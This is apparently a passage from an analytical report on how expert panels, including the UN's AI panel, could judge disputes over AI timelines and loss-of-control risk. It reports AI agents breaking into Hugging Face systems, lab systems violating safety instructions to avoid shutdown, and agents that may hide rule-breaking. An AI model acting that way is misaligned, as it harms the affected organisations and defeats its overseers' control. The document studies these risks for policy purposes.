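How the question is divided into steps may favour one side. A concerned participant in the 2023 study, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Teshi, noticed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. With five steps at 50% each, the sceptics' method gives about a 3% chance of extinction and the other gives about a 3% chance of survival. Carlsmith's argument has the first form, so a panel that adopted his premises as its agenda would be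 choosing the sceptics' method before anyone had argued about AI.

### When the authors of two rival essays met

Opponents can sometimes agree on a good deal in writing. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop that included some of the people who wrote *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which both sides revised until they were satisfied. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

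The statement has eleven points, some of which are forecasts. Both sides thought that AI might soon match or beat human experts on most existing tests, and that at the end of 2029 it might still be unable to book a flight reliably. Other points concern policy, such as keeping AI away from autonomous control of critical systems and requiring developers to be open about their safety measures. Both sides also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, and that very rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous if a company kept it secret.

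Its most useful points are about "strong AGI", which it defines as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world will not be normal at all if it arrives within a decade. They disagree about whether it will arrive. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors had median dates between 2030 and 2035, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

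A panel could sign conditional statements like these without agreeing on the date. But since both camps expect much the same from the next few years, scoring their forecasts over that period will give a sponsor little help in deciding which camp to believe.

The two sides promised to develop measurements that would distinguish their two futures earlier. Kapoor and Narayanan had already written that their view was more likely to be wrong if AI came to improve itself recursively, which provides a partial test. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues began asking AI agents to write research papers, and the results bear directly on that test. The two sides could usefully agree now on how good a paper must be, and how little human help it can have had, to count as evidence.

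In a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views and why someone committed to one worldview has trouble understanding another.

### Why they stay apart

Reasonable people can keep disagreeing because they started with different probabilities. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start with the same probabilities and know both each other's conclusions and that everyone involved is rational. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful in practice.

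Two people who agree about the evidence can still move further apart if they start from different probabilities. By Bayes's rule, a person's new odds equal their old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25%, and both accept evidence that is ten times more likely if AI will cause a catastrophe than if it won't. The sceptic rises to about 1% and the expert to about 77%, so the gap between them triples from 25 percentage points to 76. For the sceptic to reach even the expert's starting 25%, the evidence would have to be more than 300 times more likely if AI will cause a catastrophe.

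If different starting points cause the disagreement, a panel's single joint forecast mostly reflects how its members' opinions were combined. Averaging the final medians of 20% and 0.12% gives about 10%. Averaging the odds geometrically, as Rosenberg and colleagues did to combine Blake's and Yael's forecasts, gives 1.7%. Neither figure is close to either camp's median, and the first is about six times the second.

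The 2023 study better supports another explanation, that the two groups trust different kinds of evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new, and began from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this standard to the claim that humanity would soon end, while the concerned group applied it to the claim that humanity would live safely beside something more intelligent.

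More facts about AI may do little to resolve this kind of disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI. They want forecasters to say whether experts differ over facts, models or values. If such a panel reached a joint finding, it would need to say which kinds of argument it had accepted, because a reader who rejects those kinds has no reason to accept the finding.

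Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the disagreement than it was after the 2022 tournament. In the 2023 study each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding can't explain most of the gap. But 80 hours is well short of the hundreds that Muehlhauser wanted from a judge, and the concerned group had spent far fewer than 80. People also change their minds over years, often when they are no longer facing an opponent. If time is the problem, a panel that reports after two months will publish its members' first opinions, better explained, and should expect to revise them.

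Social pressure is the hardest cause to measure. For each group, the most informative event before 2030 would be a change of mind among people like themselves. If leading alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably not mere conformity, since a person may sensibly assume that someone whose judgment they trust changed sides because of new evidence. But their study can't distinguish this from group loyalty, and a participant who works in AI safety might find it hard to return to work as a sceptic.

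Participants in both of the institute's studies gave separate estimates and could keep them to the end, so the results show how little they persuaded each other. On a panel that must publish one finding, a lone dissenter can hold up the report. Such a panel would probably announce more agreement than the institute found, even if its members had changed their minds no more than the participants did.

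## What official AI panels have been able to agree on

Two panels convened by governments have published joint findings on AI. They have agreed that AI is improving quickly and that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems. Neither panel has given a date for AGI or a probability that people will lose control of AI systems, and neither was required to do so.

### Two early designs

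In October 2023 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published a proposal for an International Panel on AI Safety. Its backers included Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They modeled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published research for governments and does none of its own. The AI panel would have assessed the state of the technology, its risks and its likely effects, and estimated timelines.

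The comparison with climate science is weakest for timelines. Climate scientists can put an assumed level of emissions into a physical model and calculate the warming. Nobody has a similar model for calculating the date of AGI from an assumed level of spending, so the panel would have had to rely on trends and opinions.

By 2025 governments were negotiating over a United Nations panel on AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, which aimed to make the panel both rigorous and politically acceptable, recommended a central committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Anyone could nominate candidates, the UN Secretary-General would choose a slate, and an advisory council would approve it. Companies and civil society would each have a council to advise the experts, and up to three people with industry ties could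 join each working group.

The same group's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) added a timetable. Each working group would produce a report and then an update six months later, with extra reports on urgent topics. Each group would publish its drafts as soon as it had approved them, without waiting for the whole panel to agree.

### More than 100 experts and three futures

At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments asked for an international scientific report on AI. The latest full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, was published in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led more than 100 contributing experts. An advisory panel had one representative each from 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The independent experts had full discretion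 over the content, so the governments could advise but not veto. The acknowledgements list AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

The experts' job was to summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage them, not to recommend policies or settle disputes. They thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at about its recent rate, or speed up sharply if AI began to accelerate AI research. They did not say how likely each outcome was. Almost anything that happens by 2030 will fit one of the three, so readers can't use the forecast to test the experts' understanding of the technology.

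They also handled disagreement about loss of control by describing it. They judged that AI systems were showing early signs of the relevant abilities but could not yet escape human control for good. They reported that expert opinion varied greatly on whether later systems might do so. Some thought it implausible, while others thought it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe.

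In 2017 the JASON group reported that most computer scientists dismissed talk of an existential threat from AI. Nine years later, a much larger group with government backing treated it as a question on which informed people disagree. A sponsor who has been told that no serious scientist worries about AI can now cite an official document that says otherwise, although the document does not establish which side is right.

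### The UN's forty members

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The following February, it appointed 40 members to three-year terms from a shortlist drawn up by the Secretary-General. The panel's first report (2026) describes its mandate as "strictly scientific" and non-political. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and documents where scientists agree and disagree. Its findings may be relevant to policy, but it may not prescribe policy or consider military uses of AI.

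Under that last limit, the panel's remit excludes the risks of rival armies handing decisions to machines and of a state using AI to make biological weapons. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The membership differs from what the Oxford group wanted. According to the panel's *Panel Members* page, its members come from companies, governments and international organisations as well as universities and civil society. They were also chosen partly by geography. All five of the UN's regions are represented, and the United States and China have only two members each, the same as Germany, although American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. This makes it harder to dismiss the panel as a club of the countries that build AI, but it may also leave the panel with fewer people who have worked on the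 most capable systems.

Governments left the panel's working methods unsettled. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not outline how the panel would get its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest and on approving reports.

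The panel also had to work fast. It first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report covers seven areas, from agriculture to child safety, and its main discussion of losing control of AI takes up part of two pages. Muehlhauser had wanted each judge to spend hundreds of hours on that subject alone. Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, reported that the co-chairs saw the document as a common baseline of evidence for every government. Covering many topics briefly was a reasonable choice for that purpose.

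### Four to seven months

The panel came closest to a timeline claim when it wrote, citing "one study", that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete "has been doubling every four to seven months". It added that if the trend continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

A chart later in the report suggests that the range of four to seven months mostly reflects a change over time rather than a margin of error. The chart uses METR's time horizons, the measure of task length that LEAP's forecasters also had to predict. These doubled every 6.6 months before October 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards. METR reported in November 2026 that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, below the panel's range.

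If a system can do a task that takes a person four hours, its time horizon has to grow tenfold before it can do one that takes a 40-hour working week. That is log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings, which would take 13 months at the fast end of the range, where each doubling takes four months, and 23 months at the slow end, where each takes seven. The panel's "soon" covers both, and the panel doesn't say which is more likely or how long the trend will last.

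The panel had better evidence for its claims about what had already happened. The best score on FrontierMath had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel concluded that progress had not slowed and might be accelerating. This finding was clear enough that a sceptic could have disputed it with other measurements.

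The panel was much vaguer about the future. It expected larger models and early agents in the short term, then networks of agents and AI that can reason about causes. In the long term, it expected "self-organizing and self-improving agents" and an exponential acceleration of the technology. It gave no dates for these periods or probabilities for these events.

This forecast is surprisingly bold for a panel that says so little about dates. The AAAI's panel doubted in 2009 that there would be an intelligence explosion, and AI that improves itself is the main step in the argument for one. The UN panel lists self-improving AI as a possible trajectory, but the summary of the same chapter says that the field is advancing towards it. A reader can't tell whether all 40 members expect this or a few wrote it and the rest did not object.

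### A ruling on risk, with the numbers left out

The panel was more definite about risk arguments than about timelines. It stated that there were no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and that laboratory tests had shown systems violating safety instructions to avoid shutdown. It also found that the risk of losing control grows significantly as people give AI systems more freedom to act. These are claims about engineering and system behaviour, which experts can check. They support parts of Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, on how hard safe systems are to build and whether unsafe ones will seek power.

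But a risk can grow significantly and still be very small. The panel didn't say how large the risk was to begin with or give a range of expert opinion, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 25% could both have signed the report.

The panel handled economics quite differently, setting out forecasts that vary by a factor of ten or more. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. At the high end, in a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel also gave the median from a large survey of economists and explained that they disagreed mostly about how the economy would absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI would advance. A sponsor would want to know much the same things about loss of control, and estimates of that risk were also available, including those of the superforecasters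 and AI experts in the 2022 tournament.

The report ends by listing areas where the panel could not yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, the environment and the use of AI to make biological weapons. The panel offered these only as examples. The list leaves out the pace of progress and the chance of losing control of AI, although experts disagree about both at least as much as they do about productivity.

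A disclaimer near the front says that the report represents "a broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. This is sensible for a document that 40 people wrote in three months, but it makes each sentence weaker as evidence because a reader doesn't know how many members accept it.

The two official panels' reports are also not independent. Bengio chaired one panel and co-chaired the other, and the UN panel cites the international report repeatedly, including for the warning that governments face an "evidence dilemma", since by the time they have good evidence of a danger it may be too late to act. A sponsor should therefore count agreement between the two as rather less than two separate opinions.

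### The brief on the summer's incident

The UN panel's first real test came within weeks, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face in July 2026. On 21 September, while world leaders were meeting in New York, the panel published an unedited advance version of a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Two months is very fast for an official scientific body. The narrower question suited the panel because its members had an event to examine. They drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research.

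The panel separated what had happened from what might happen. The table is based on the panel's page introducing the brief and its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

| What the panel said the incident showed | What it left open |
|---|---|
| A misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together outside a laboratory | How likely a severe loss of control is, and when one might happen |
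| People stopped the activity | Whether people could stop more capable agents |
| Greater capability can help misaligned agents find loopholes and hide what they do | Whether today's safeguards will work on agents that understand them and can plan around them |
| AI failures can cross company and national borders | What patterns exist across incidents, since no company or country sees enough of them |

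The UN panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The international report had used a stricter definition, in which people have no clear way to regain control. The UN's definition covers temporary losses, such as a company losing control of its agents for an afternoon. The summer's incident was at most a warning under the stricter definition, because people did stop it. Comparing the two documents without noting this difference makes the experts seem to have changed their minds more than they did.

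In its press release, the panel gives two interpretations of the incident. Its default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are improving more slowly than AI. Its graver concern is that companies' current training methods can give agents goals nobody intended, and that agents may then break safety rules on purpose and hide it.

Careless security and the training can both explain the incident, but they call for different remedies. Ordinary engineering would fix much of the problem if careless security was the main cause, but if the training was, better security would only delay another incident. The panel does not say how much of the incident each explains. This would have been a good question to ask it, because experts could investigate it without predicting anything.

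The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the lack of a prediction as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This is a fair position, since not knowing a probability is no reason to think it is low. It is also no reason to think it is high, which some of the coverage missed. In *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*, Wright (2026) wrote that, according to the panel, any safeguards the industry adopts today will soon become obsolete. The panel had said only that the incident leaves open whether they will work, though its own press release had encouraged the stronger reading by announcing that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

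The brief comes close to breaking the rule against prescribing policy. As Wright quotes it, the panel concluded that although the probability of such events is uncertain, their severity means that "risk management requires far greater attention and resources". The UN describes the brief as reviewing options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any. But calling for far more attention and resources is a recommendation, and it depends on a judgment about which losses matter, even if most people would share that judgment. The brief shows how hard it is to separate facts from policy, as Kantrowitz wanted, even when the mandate requires it.

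### What the critics object to

A week after the preliminary report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). It argued that the panel had played down its members' disagreements, although its mandate was to document them. The researchers wanted the panel to explain how it reaches a conclusion when members differ, publish minority views and state its confidence in each finding.

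This is their best point, and the contrast between the chapters on economics and on loss of control supports it. They slightly overstate it by quoting the disclaimer as saying that no member endorses every point, when it says only that no member is expected to endorse every point.

They also object that the panel relies on evidence from the companies it is assessing. The panel itself warned that developers largely design their own safety tests and choose which results to share. But Tucker and colleagues say the panel's own claims about what AI can do, including the doubling time of four to seven months, rest heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence".

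The complaint fits other passages better than it fits the doubling time, because that was measured by METR, which is not an AI developer. For example, the panel's account of what Anthropic's Mythos model can do in cybersecurity draws largely on Anthropic's own publications, though Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supplied some of the evidence. A panel without access to unreleased models has few alternatives, since often only the developer has run the tests, but it could at least mark which findings nobody outside the company has checked. The September brief did better by naming its sources and including an outside investigation.

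Tucker and colleagues suspect that the report gives prominence to catastrophic risk because some of the panel's best-known members work on it. They don't question these members' integrity, but want to know how the panel chose its topics. The request is reasonable, but the suspicion doesn't fit the report very well, because most of its pages deal with health, education, work, human rights, languages and children.

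Their remaining worry is influence from donors and governments. The panel names its donors, which are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It does not give the amounts or any conditions, and it publishes no declarations of its members' interests. The researchers say plainly that this is not evidence of capture. (One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.)

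The IPCC's best-known weakness is that governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line, and the researchers thought it unclear whether the AI panel faced anything similar. The panel addressed this in its September press release, saying that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval and that the UN staff who support it do not direct its scientific work. The July report had already said that the panel had full discretion over the content and that members had promised not to take instructions from any government.

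In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties are a good reason to publish declarations of interest, but they don't show that anybody changed a finding, and the brief the panel had released four days earlier was unflattering to OpenAI.

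The writer Eryk Salvaggio makes a different criticism. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones and finds that the definitions have gradually stopped mentioning the people who build AI.

| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | How it describes autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
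| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit", with no source given | Systems vary in it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit", with no source given | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
| UN panel, 2026 | Objectives not mentioned | Systems have varying degrees of it |

The panel instead describes AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from experience. Salvaggio thinks this language makes AI sound like a creature nobody made, and that policies based on it will overlook the companies responsible. He connects this language to Bengio's warnings about existential risk, which he thinks give the industry free advertising by making its products sound powerful.

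Salvaggio's comparison of definitions is accurate and useful, but the title goes too far, because the rest of the report contains a good deal about the makers. Salvaggio himself quotes its statement that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm. The panel also reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that those companies make many decisions about safeguards and release internally.

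His point about advertising may be true of some companies' motives, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are correct. The wording does matter for risk arguments, though, because one of the main disputes is whether AI systems form goals that nobody gave them. A panel has no clear way to state that question if its definition leaves out where objectives come from.

### A panel to say whether AGI exists

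The most specific question given to any AI panel came from a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Until then, OpenAI could have cut back some of Microsoft's rights by making the declaration on its own.

A great deal of money depended on the panel's verdict, because OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, even if AGI came first.

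In some ways this resembled a science court. The two sides had opposite interests, since OpenAI would gain from a finding that AGI existed and Microsoft would lose. The panel would also have judged a system it could test, which is far easier than predicting when AGI will arrive. But the announcement did not say who would choose the experts or what definition they would use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and experts could argue for months about which work counts, how reliable the system must be and what it may cost to run. LEAP's organisers had to settle these points before they could ask for a forecast.

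The terms changed within six months. In April 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a fixed total. A finding that AGI exists would therefore no longer end the payments, and the panel lost most of its purpose. The companies may have had several reasons for the change, but the new terms are easier to enforce because a fixed end date doesn't require expert judgment.

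## How to build a panel, and how much its verdict should count

A sponsor who wants a verdict on AI timelines has to make the choices that Microsoft and OpenAI left open, such as who picks the experts and what counts as AGI, before the panel starts reading. These choices are easier to weigh with a real claim in mind, and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, made a suitable one on 10 November 2026.

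Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029.

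METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved them more than any other evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

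### The question and the people

Whoever words the question can partly determine the answer. Anthropic set its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress": roughly, its models must improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the study, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. A panel would first have to agree on how to measure progress and what "plausibly" requires.

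Similar phrases can also refer to different claims. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company is aiming for an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but this system would work under human supervision. Someone could expect OpenAI to succeed and still think the AI Futures Project is wrong. If a sponsor words the question alone, the losing side can call it loaded, so the sponsor should let the two sides draft it together. This will take longer and probably produce a narrower question, but neither side can disown it later. The sponsor should keep a veto over questions that no longer matter to the decision.

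Judges from inside the field know which results are fragile, but many work for AI companies or might like to. Even METR had this problem when one member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A statistician from another field is unlikely to get such an offer but would need weeks to learn what the benchmarks measure. JASON's scientists were neutral and still misjudged AGI, partly because they relied on AI researchers' opinions. A sensible panel for the 2027 claim would have a majority of people who know about measurement and forecasting, and a few AI researchers to correct basic misunderstandings. Sarma and colleagues would add econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology.

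It would be easy to find advocates on both sides of this claim. Lifland could argue for 2027, and Ramez Naam, who thinks such forecasts badly overestimate what AI can do in real work, could argue against it. Advocates know where the other side's case is weak, but both have defended their views in public and would find it awkward to concede points at a hearing. It would help if they first exchanged written lists of claims, as in a science court, and argued in person only about the claims still in dispute.

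The judges also need paid time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours. Ten judges who each spent the 400 hours Muehlhauser had in mind would work 4,000 hours and cost $1.2 million at an assumed $300 an hour. Requiring more hours makes the verdict better informed, but it also delays the verdict and means fewer eminent people will agree to take part.

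### Getting inside the companies

A panel that sees only public models may get the trend wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could believe the company had made one jump and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models rule out that reading, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

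METR got unusually good access. Anthropic showed it data on training, computing power and unreleased models, along with forecasts for a future model, and METR's staff held about fifteen interviews. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the removals leave outsiders unable to check the main conclusion.

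METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A panel may be refused access if it demands complete freedom to publish, but if it accepts any terms, it may end up giving credibility to a company's account of itself.

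METR's terms with Anthropic are a good minimum. METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which lets some readers see more than others. For example, a second group could read the full version in confidence and say publicly whether it agreed, so that the public, which would still have to trust someone, wouldn't have to rely on a single organisation.

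### Test questions, votes and dissents

Access to a company would also help a panel weight its members by Cooke's method. The company's private data, such as the scores of its unreleased models, would supply plenty of test questions, and panelists could write down their estimates before anyone opened the files.

Many people would have done badly on such a test in 2026. In August, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The group now infers from METR's study that it was. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. But a test like this mostly measures how closely people follow the industry, and those who follow it closely may be no better at predicting when a trend will break. Some distinguished scientists will also refuse to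 take the test.

The panel should vote on each claim separately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought these models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A single overall grade would have hidden the second finding.

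A panel that votes on each premise separately and publishes only the majorities can appear to endorse an argument that most of its members reject. Suppose a conclusion needs two premises, and Ann accepts both, Bob only the first and Carol only the second. Each premise wins by two votes to one, but only Ann accepts the conclusion. The panel should therefore also ask each member about the conclusion directly.

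Signed dissents would show readers who disagrees and why, and let them check years later who was right. However, readers may simply adopt the view of whichever member they already liked, and members whose employers have a stake in the answer may stay quiet rather than sign. But readers learn much less from an anonymous dissent because they can't weigh the dissenter's record or interests, so people who won't sign their reasons probably shouldn't be on the panel.

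Finally, the report needs a review date. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. They also suggest events that should prompt a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. But frequent reviews tire the members and tempt them to react to every new model. Six months seems a reasonable interval, with an earlier meeting if one of these events happens.

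### From 27 hours to a year's work

A panel on the 2027 claim could start with METR's time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If horizons keep doubling every *d* months, they will reach *H* hours after *d* × log₂(*H*/27) months.

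| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | About 9 months | About 18 months |
| A work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | About 22 months | About 43 months |

Before METR revised its tests in early 2026, it estimated a long-run doubling time of seven months, which is also the slow end of the UN panel's range. Models would reach a work-month in the late summer of 2027 at the faster pace and in mid-2028 at the slower one. Even at the faster pace, their horizon at the end of 2027 would be about 350 hours, or roughly two months of work, which is well short of a work-year. So anyone who relies on this trend to predict superhuman AI researchers in 2027 has to believe that a two-month horizon is long enough, or that the trend will steepen.

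The panel could check the measurements first. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and for tasks where METR had to estimate the time because nobody succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move every date in the fast column by about four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong. METR has the data to settle this, and the panel could ask for it.

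Extending the measurements to longer tasks would cost more. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. At the same rate, 50 work-month tasks would cost more than $5 million. A work-year task would take a person a year to finish, and at the current pace time horizons would grow tenfold in that year.

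The panel could then check how each forecaster fitted the trend. ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Fitting a line to the whole period will give later dates than using only the last year. Early in 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once a training method called reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. Judges could at least make each forecaster say which period they used and why.

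The fit behind METR's other result, that the pace at Anthropic doubled, needs the same scrutiny. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lifland and colleagues could rerun their forecast at 1.4 and show the panel how much the 2027 date changes.

The step from tasks to jobs is harder to check, and most of the disagreement is about that step. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated horizons from models' general benchmark scores and compared them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If real work lags by a constant factor of 33, or five doublings, each date in the fast column would be delayed by 18 months. Naam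 thinks the gap is growing, which would delay the dates further.

Other evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. We would expect a system with a 27-hour horizon to complete far more if the tasks were like METR's. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But Naam's critics reply that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two. A panel with access could test the first reply by asking human researchers to attempt a sample of the tasks that AI failed.

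A panel would have to estimate the time horizon at which AI replaces a researcher, because there is no established figure to look up. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it was unclear what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would, which was one reason they looked for other methods. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had earlier reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut his own horizon requirement, measured at 80% success, from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, this change brought the date forward by about six months.

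*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has a measure of AI ability on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature. If so, the move from 27 to 54 hours might be much easier or much harder than the move from one to two. The 2027 forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so it depends partly on choices that companies and governments haven't made yet.

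### How far to move

Suppose the panel has done all this and reports that it found no fatal flaw in the case for 2027. A reader who initially gave the claim a 30% chance needs to know how often a panel would report this if the claim were true and how often if it were false. For example, these probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.6. The second is high because a forecast can be wrong without containing a mistake that a panel could find.

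If the panel finds no fatal flaw, Bayes's rule puts the reader's new probability at (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 39%, so the report should raise it by nine points. If the panel does find one, the probability should fall by about twenty points, to (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 10%.

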